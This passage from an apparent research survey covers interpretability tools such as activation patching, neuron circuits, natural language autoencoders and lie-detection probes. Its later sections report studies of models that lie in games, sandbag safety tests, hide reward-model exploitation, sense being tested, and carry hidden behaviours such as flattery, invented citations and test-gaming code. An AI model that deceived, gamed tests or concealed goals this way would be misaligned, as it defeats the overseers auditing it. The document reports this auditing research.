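Feucht and colleagues found the dimensions for the sum with an algorithm that searches for whatever changes the answer as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can find a direction the model does not normally use, as in the earlier example with French and English text.

In that example, no later layer used the first number, and the second was always 0 in normal use. To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues discard the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. Here that leaves only the second number, which is 0 for both languages, so copying it changes nothing and the apparent success disappears.

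They found the same problem in GPT-2 small. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives away a bottle of milk, the model has to predict that Mary receives it. Copying the value of one direction in the layer 8 MLP from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 46.7%. Copying the MLP's entire activation instead slightly increased the preference, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally carries this information. After they discarded the unreadable part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

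A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, reducing the preference by 140.7% before the correction and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers "John" on average. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they consider it implausible that this would happen in so many layers.

The same doubt applies to the steering results for Llama, although Makelov and colleagues did not test Llama. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask for tests of alternative pathways before they count a successful edit as strong evidence for a mechanism. The addition result meets this standard fairly well, because Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream, where the problem is less likely, and the drop to 24% shows that Llama depends on the neurons they found.

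### Tracing circuits through neurons

If 28 neurons can account for most of a layer's contribution to addition, researchers may not need a learned dictionary to trace a computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Transluce by comparing neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with the SAEs from *Llama Scope*. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For both neurons and SAE features, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values.

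About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. SAE circuits of similar size did no better. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits based on that output were about 100 times larger.

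Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. But a circuit also includes the connections between neurons. When Arora and colleagues limited the connections as well as the neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the preference.

They also asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any of the groups except "state" changed the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

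This closely matches what Anthropic found with transcoders in a different model, which is a good sign for both methods. The explanation is still partial, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and the other 234 also affected the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since made tracing much faster. In *ADAG* (2026), they traced 10,000 maths problems in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four graphics processors.

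Shabalin and Piotrowski give further reasons to take neurons seriously. On Gemma 3 4B, once they had trained a simple linear correction, keeping only the most active neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. The transcoder features that resembled neurons were also more reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 78% of the features that reappeared in a second training run were close copies of neurons. That share fell to 48% with a million features, so wide transcoders also find many reproducible features that are not close copies of single neurons.

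Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases and found that transcoder features did this much better than neurons. The example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to 0% for neurons.

### The dispute over superposition

Goodfire, which built its first product on SAE features, now argues that researchers should study neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis that the field had misread the evidence for superposition.

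Cammarata's argument begins with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that shows the same thing.

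He also has a different explanation for why almost no neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable, blaming flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After he made standard improvements to the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular types of car. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, as they should have if lack of space causes the mixing.

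Cammarata thinks most neurons that still seem to mix concepts started with one concept and grew to include related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think they had nothing in common. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job and 7% had two related ones. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

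Weak activations are central to the dispute. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but that neurons did worse when weaker activations were included. This matters little if the model hardly uses the weaker ones. Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses them. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

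That is strong evidence that most activations contribute little on average. If the loss were 2 nats, for example, it would rise by 0.058 nats, and the correct token's probability would typically fall by about 6%. But the effects could be larger on rare words or difficult tasks.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage.

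These results weaken the case that neurons are too tangled to interpret, but they do not rule out superposition in the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so some of their output directions must overlap, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

No detailed reply to Goodfire seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The paper by Shabalin and Piotrowski comes closest, though it does not respond to Goodfire directly. It supports the claim about strong activations, but its results on two-word phrases suggest that a dictionary can capture some specific concepts that neurons do not.

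Goodfire's main figures for language models come from Qwen, and it reports similar results for larger models such as Kimi K3. Nobody has published the same tests for Llama, so we don't know what share of Llama's neurons have one main job or how many weak activations the model could do without. The Qwen3.6 result may not carry over, because Llama 3 models send every token through the same MLPs instead of routing tokens to different experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 matched 20.1% of the two-word phrases, far more than neurons in ordinary models did, but Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. The Llama evidence so far covers verb agreement, state capitals, arithmetic and a few other short tasks, in which researchers knew the right answer and could guess many of the steps in advance.

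## Can another model describe activations in words?

Researchers tracing how Llama names a state capital had to pick out individual neurons and sort them into groups by hand. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, could save much of that work. But like other large language models, it can write fluent sentences that are false.

### Asking questions about an activation

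An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. A researcher gives it activations from the model under study and asks, for example, "What language is this text in?" Training it requires questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from one training dataset, in which a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics and the assistant agrees. The oracle receives an activation from this conversation, along with a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.

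Oracles are convenient for checking a suspicion, but they can guess an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, simply rewording a question changed scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained them on a single narrow set of questions, so better-trained oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

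### Rebuilding an activation from its description

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description t. The reconstructor reads only t and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to make ĥ match h:

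loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where t = verbalizer(h) and ĥ = reconstructor(t)

An SAE has a similar objective, but an NLA describes the activation in text instead of with a short list of features. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open-weight models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

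This loss does not require readable English, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the beginning of a text and writes a summary of what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned in the warm start.

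The released NLAs scale h and ĥ to length one, so the squared error is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. If c is 0.925, for example, the error is 0.15. If the average squared distance between activations and their mean is 0.5, the explained variance is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70. Because the scaling removes each activation's length, these figures are not directly comparable with those for SAEs.

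NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, raising explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### The version for Llama 3.3 70B

Anthropic's researchers released NLAs for four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The Llama version describes activations from the residual stream at layer 53 of 80. Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page lists 71 billion parameters for its verbalizer and 47 billion for its reconstructor, so the two take up about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. People without the hardware to run them can use the Llama version on Neuronpedia. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed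 a default limit of 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or about 1,900 tokens an hour.

The hosting company Featherless AI's page for the verbalizer, *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026), gives an explained variance of 0.80 on the training data, which was half chat and half web text. Hugging Face's *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* page gives an equivalent figure of 0.752 for the smallest model.

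Independent scores come from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They gave only the descriptions to another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It had to identify properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates, and predict whether the model under study would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. They also had it check each claim in a description against the text. All scores are percentages:

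| Model | Properties of the text | Continuation | Answer, refuse or clarify (F1) | Claims the text does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |

The Llama descriptions therefore contain plenty of information about the text but are the least useful of the four for predicting what the model will do.

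The Llama NLA also degrades most when its model is fine-tuned. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied each NLA to 20 fine-tuned versions of its model, each trained to conceal a different secret word. On prompts related to the secret, explained variance fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for Llama, while for the other three models it fell slightly or rose.

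### Invented details

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions produced by natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contained hallucinations at a substantial rate. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, its NLA produced a description that quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", although the couplet contains no jacket. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description got the subject right but named a source that the passage did not mention.

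Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give little weight to single statements. But a verbalizer can also repeat a mistake. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that "book", one of their 20 secret words, often appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret word.

The last column of the table gives the share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support. In the Llama descriptions, these claims take up 57% of the tokens. Some may still be correct about the activation, which can contain inferences the text doesn't state. Others are wrong. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description from an NLA for Qwen gave it as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two more wrong names.

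It is unclear whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Their combined measure of the two correlated with explained variance at between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this does not show that better reconstruction causes the errors. But the loss can reward a false detail. The wrong names for Jonn Hart may have helped the reconstructor by indicating that the text was giving somebody's real name.

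The loss can also fail to reward a true description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess has the same expected squared error as with no description. Lek and colleagues therefore also give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right over up. On Gemma 3 12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported with this method, compared with 77.8% with the standard one, and the descriptions were about as useful.

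A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude score the claims during a short final phase of training for Qwen3 8B. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate with little damage elsewhere. When they used such a reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. No published work tests either remedy on Llama.

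### The search for a hidden motivation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA helps an auditor investigate a model with a known flaw. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to please reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on artificial documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

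The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations and found a mention of known biases in reward models.

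This is an improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits it found. It raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the training data, where the agent mostly looked at data from the later stages. It didn't help when the agent could search only the first stage's data, because a search for "reward model" found the documents about the fictional study almost immediately. The scoring may also favour NLAs slightly, because the researchers added a rule that gives credit for evidence from inside the model, which is the kind an NLA provides. They added the rule because they thought the earlier ones undervalued such evidence.

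The layer mattered too. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The released Llama NLA also reads a layer at that depth, and nobody has published a comparison with an NLA that reads an earlier layer.

### Do descriptions reveal more than the text?

A description of an activation may only repeat what anyone could learn from the text the model was reading. It may also include facts that the verbalizer knows but the activation did not contain. For instance, a description of an activation that represents Oslo may mention Norway even if the model under study was not using the fact that Oslo is in Norway. Millicent Li and colleagues investigated these problems in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods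 Convey Privileged Information?* Lek and colleagues cite it as evidence that descriptions can reflect the verbalizer's own knowledge.

The audit has this problem because the researchers trained the NLA on general text but started from a copy of the flawed model, whose weights already contained the fictional study. The mentions of reward models could have come from the activations, the verbalizer's weights or both. Either source would give an auditor true information about the flawed model, but only the activations would show what the model was representing at that moment.

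Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided this problem because their NLAs came from the original models, which had never learned the secret words. They tested four original models, including Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the fine-tuned and original models the same neutral prompts and had the NLA describe the difference between their activations. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. Neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's weights contained the secret, so it must have come from the activations. This is good evidence that verbalizers can reveal something the text does not, at least when the fine-tuning is narrow and the original model is available for comparison.

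Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that an ordinary model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3 8B to estimate a blogger's age, a book's period or the native language of a person writing in English. For almost every one of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen could not report from the text, but a stronger model could infer much of it directly: Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. Part of the descriptions' advantage may also come from the warm start, in which the verbalizer learned from summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

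A related question is whether a model has access to information about itself that other models lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. An earlier study with the same two models did find an advantage on a narrower task, so the question remains open.

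### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a more basic objection. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the reconstruction loss does not depend on whether the second is true. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the loss only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

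Steering provides a partial answer. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of the couplet, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the line then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description made odd answers more common.

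Šekrst and Geld accept these results but correctly point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. A successful steering test gives researchers good reason to believe the particular claim they tested, but a high explained variance does not justify the same confidence in the untested claims in the same description.

They apply the same argument to Anthropic's best-known use of NLAs, detecting when Claude suspects it is being tested. The descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and steering towards or away from the idea of a test moved it in the expected direction. But an activation that only represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format could produce the same results. The NLA does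 detect a difference between tests and ordinary use, but it is less certain that this difference amounts to a belief about being tested.

Bazzani and Mossing found direct evidence that better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful descriptions. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, reconstruction had improved further, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used to solve maths problems. The descriptions had also stopped getting better at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. One possible reason is that details useful to an auditor contribute little to the reconstruction, so training replaces them with details that contribute more.

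If descriptions explain behaviour, they should help people predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on real conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program with the function randomNum(max, min), treating "max" as the highest number it could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They collected 1,294 possible changes of this kind for Gemma, with effects on its behaviour ranging from large to almost none.

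Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which changes would matter. It saw the conversation and could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. Its AUROC was 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.810 with the oracle, 0.808 with the NLA and 0.812 with the SAE. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA. Nor did the tools help with Qwen3 8B, although similar tools had helped auditors with deliberately modified models, including those in AuditBench.

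The tools did affect the predictions. The NLA changed Claude's answer in 16% of cases where the edit mattered, but mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. Among 479 edits that did change Gemma's behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection, since a description can identify an activation without saying what it causes. Another possibility is that the activation at a single token does not contain the cause, in which case a better verbalizer would not help.

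Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can check by other means. One hypothesis explained why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly presented the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues questioned how much the NLA had contributed to this and three similar discoveries. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. The models' first three guesses included the right cause at least 60% of the time.

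These tests cover behaviour whose cause is visible in the prompt, where reading the conversation already works well. The advantage in the audit came from a motivation that the conversation did not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools only on Gemma and Qwen, but they have published their code. Investigating a new model costs about $3,300 in Claude fees, plus the cost of running the model, so many research groups could afford a similar test of the Llama 3.3 70B NLA.

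## Can these tools expose lies and hidden behaviour?

A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be lying or mistaken. Researchers usually call a statement a lie only if the model believes it to be false, and they take its belief to be whatever answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. The activations behind a lie might differ from those behind an honest mistake, even when the wording is the same.

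### Turning deception features up and down

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested language models with a party game in which players secretly belong to two teams. They gave each model an invented record of the game up to its sixth round and made it the hidden leader of one team. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth, and nobody enforced the game's rule against lying. All 38 models lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, which is too few to compare one model with another.

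DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's interface to find features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels related to deception, then changed their values. The model still lied, claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs, even with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 or +1. They tested more than 100 such features and found none that stopped the lies. They could, however, keep the model from mentioning bananas by changing a feature for bananas.

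The main text does not give the number of trials run at each setting, and a few trials can easily miss a partial effect. If a feature cut the rate of lying from 100% to 80%, five trials would still all produce lies about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The result also fits Goodfire's finding with Llama 3 8B that preventing a behaviour often took several features at once.

The contrast with bananas is not very surprising, because anyone can see whether a text mentions bananas, but whether "I am a Snail" is true depends on the speaker's role. A feature that responds to stories about con artists could be correctly labelled "deception" and still play no part when the model itself lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues saw signs of this in Gemma 2, where features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in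 interactions was reliably active.

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got large effects by changing deception features in the same Llama model, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial they changed two to four deception and role-play features at once. Llama answered yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 16% of 50 with them turned up. They suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences, but they do not conclude that it is conscious.

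Nobody knows the right answer to that question, so the experiment cannot show which reply was honest. Berg and colleagues ran a more useful test by making the same changes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Llama scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, and the difference went the same way in 28 of 29 categories.

The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Features can shift answers on a quiz without controlling whether the model lies to win a game, especially when the prompt tells it to play ruthlessly. The quiz result might also have arisen because turning up deception features damaged the model's recall. When Goodfire turned up its pirate feature, Llama got facts about the Andromeda Galaxy wrong, but it wasn't lying. Comparing answers with the deception features turned down and turned up can't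 distinguish a less honest model from a more confused one.

DeLeeuw and colleagues were more successful when they ignored the feature labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared SAE activations between answers that made the trade and answers that refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the features that differed most in the 8B model had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels describe the content of the answers, and a person could sort the answers just as well by reading them.

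### Probes trained on examples of lying

A probe avoids the problem of labels because researchers train it directly on honest and dishonest examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple material, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including ones in which the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. The probes separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

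Those results are far better than any that labelled deception features have produced. In 2026, several groups tested whether such probes also work on other kinds of lie.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and worked well on the other four. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further kinds of lie, and probes from earlier studies also failed.

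One of the two tests involved flattery of an expert. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. This definition is questionable because a model might change its mind when an expert disagrees, and a lie detector should not flag that. In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. In both tests, the fault may lie with the definition rather than the probe.

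When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them. The activations therefore contain a direction that works across these datasets, but training on a single kind doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues could also predict very accurately which probes would transfer. They compared two probe directions, w_A and w_B, by their cosine similarity, but weighted it by Σ, the covariance of the test activations, which describes how much these vary in each direction:

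similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Suppose the probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose ordinary cosine is 0. If the test activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98. The probes produce nearly the same scores because their weights differ only in the second dimension, which varies much less than the first. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The weighted measure is less useful as a warning system, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

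Chat training seems to have made flattery harder to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattery in a base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a harder collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. For *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues used five datasets from the benchmark and a sixth of honest and dishonest instructions. They trained each probe on one dataset, at layer 40 of Llama, and tested it on all six. The probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the others. They did worse than guessing in 6 of the 30 pairings of a training dataset with a different test dataset.

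In the most difficult dataset, the model lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does. The benchmark's own probe, at layer 20 of Llama, scored 0.12, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 scored 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

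Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every lie scores 3 and every honest answer to the same type of question scores 1, AUROC is a perfect 1. But if ordinary conversations have raised the threshold to 5, the probe misses every lie.

Even the AUROC of 0.936 is less impressive than it seems, because a simple rule that uses no activations scores almost as high. The model denies knowledge in 125 of the 139 lies and 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Calling every denial a lie therefore catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags about 7% of the honest answers, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.90 − 0.07)/2, or about 0.92.

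To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only answers with the exact words "I do not know the answer." On these 78 lies and 112 honest answers, the layer 40 probe now scored 0.779. They also built a direction from 60 questions that Llama can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details about real places, with the same scripted denial after each one. This direction scored 0.793. These are real signals, but 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733 on the same answers. The lies and honest denials also respond to different questions, so the direction might detect subject matter rather than whether Llama knows the answer.

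Probes often fail on new material, but they did much better on a set of Llama's answers from the UK AI Security Institute, which contains 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers given under unfamiliar system prompts. The layer 40 probe scored 0.971, even though it was trained only on honest and dishonest instructions.

In practice, the share of lies a detector catches with few false alarms matters more than its AUROC. Al Zami and colleagues set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers in the same dataset. The best of six detectors caught 47% of Llama's lies on average, and none reached half on any of the four models. The 95% to 99% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported came from an easier test, which measured false alarms on ordinary chats.

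SAE features have not solved the problem of transfer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained the same kinds of probe on raw activations and on SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B. Logistic regression probes did no better with SAE features than with raw activations on any of four kinds of lie. For denied knowledge, they scored 0.35 with raw activations and 0.31 with features. The researchers did not test Llama, but they also found that the best training data and the best layer varied with the kind of lie. They suggest using several specialised probes instead of one general lie detector.

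### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A probe can only test for something the auditor already suspects, and an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model may not know what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a benchmark for this situation, *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another writes code only to satisfy the tests and presents it as a complete solution.

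Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method (supervised fine-tuning) or a stricter one (KTO). Applying each combination of methods to 14 behaviours produced 56 models, all of which still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

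The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set system prompts and hold long conversations with the model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if a language model judged any of them to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

With nothing but ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of the audits. The other 12 sets each added one tool:

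- Three tools changed how the agent could prompt the model. In text completion, the model continues a plain text without any chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer.
- Three more did the same things in bulk. An extra language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.
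- One gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had already held with the model.
- Five used the model's internals: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into predicted tokens.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion in bulk | 58.0% |
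| User sampling in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and steering towards confession. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but no white-box tool came close to the best prompting tools overall.

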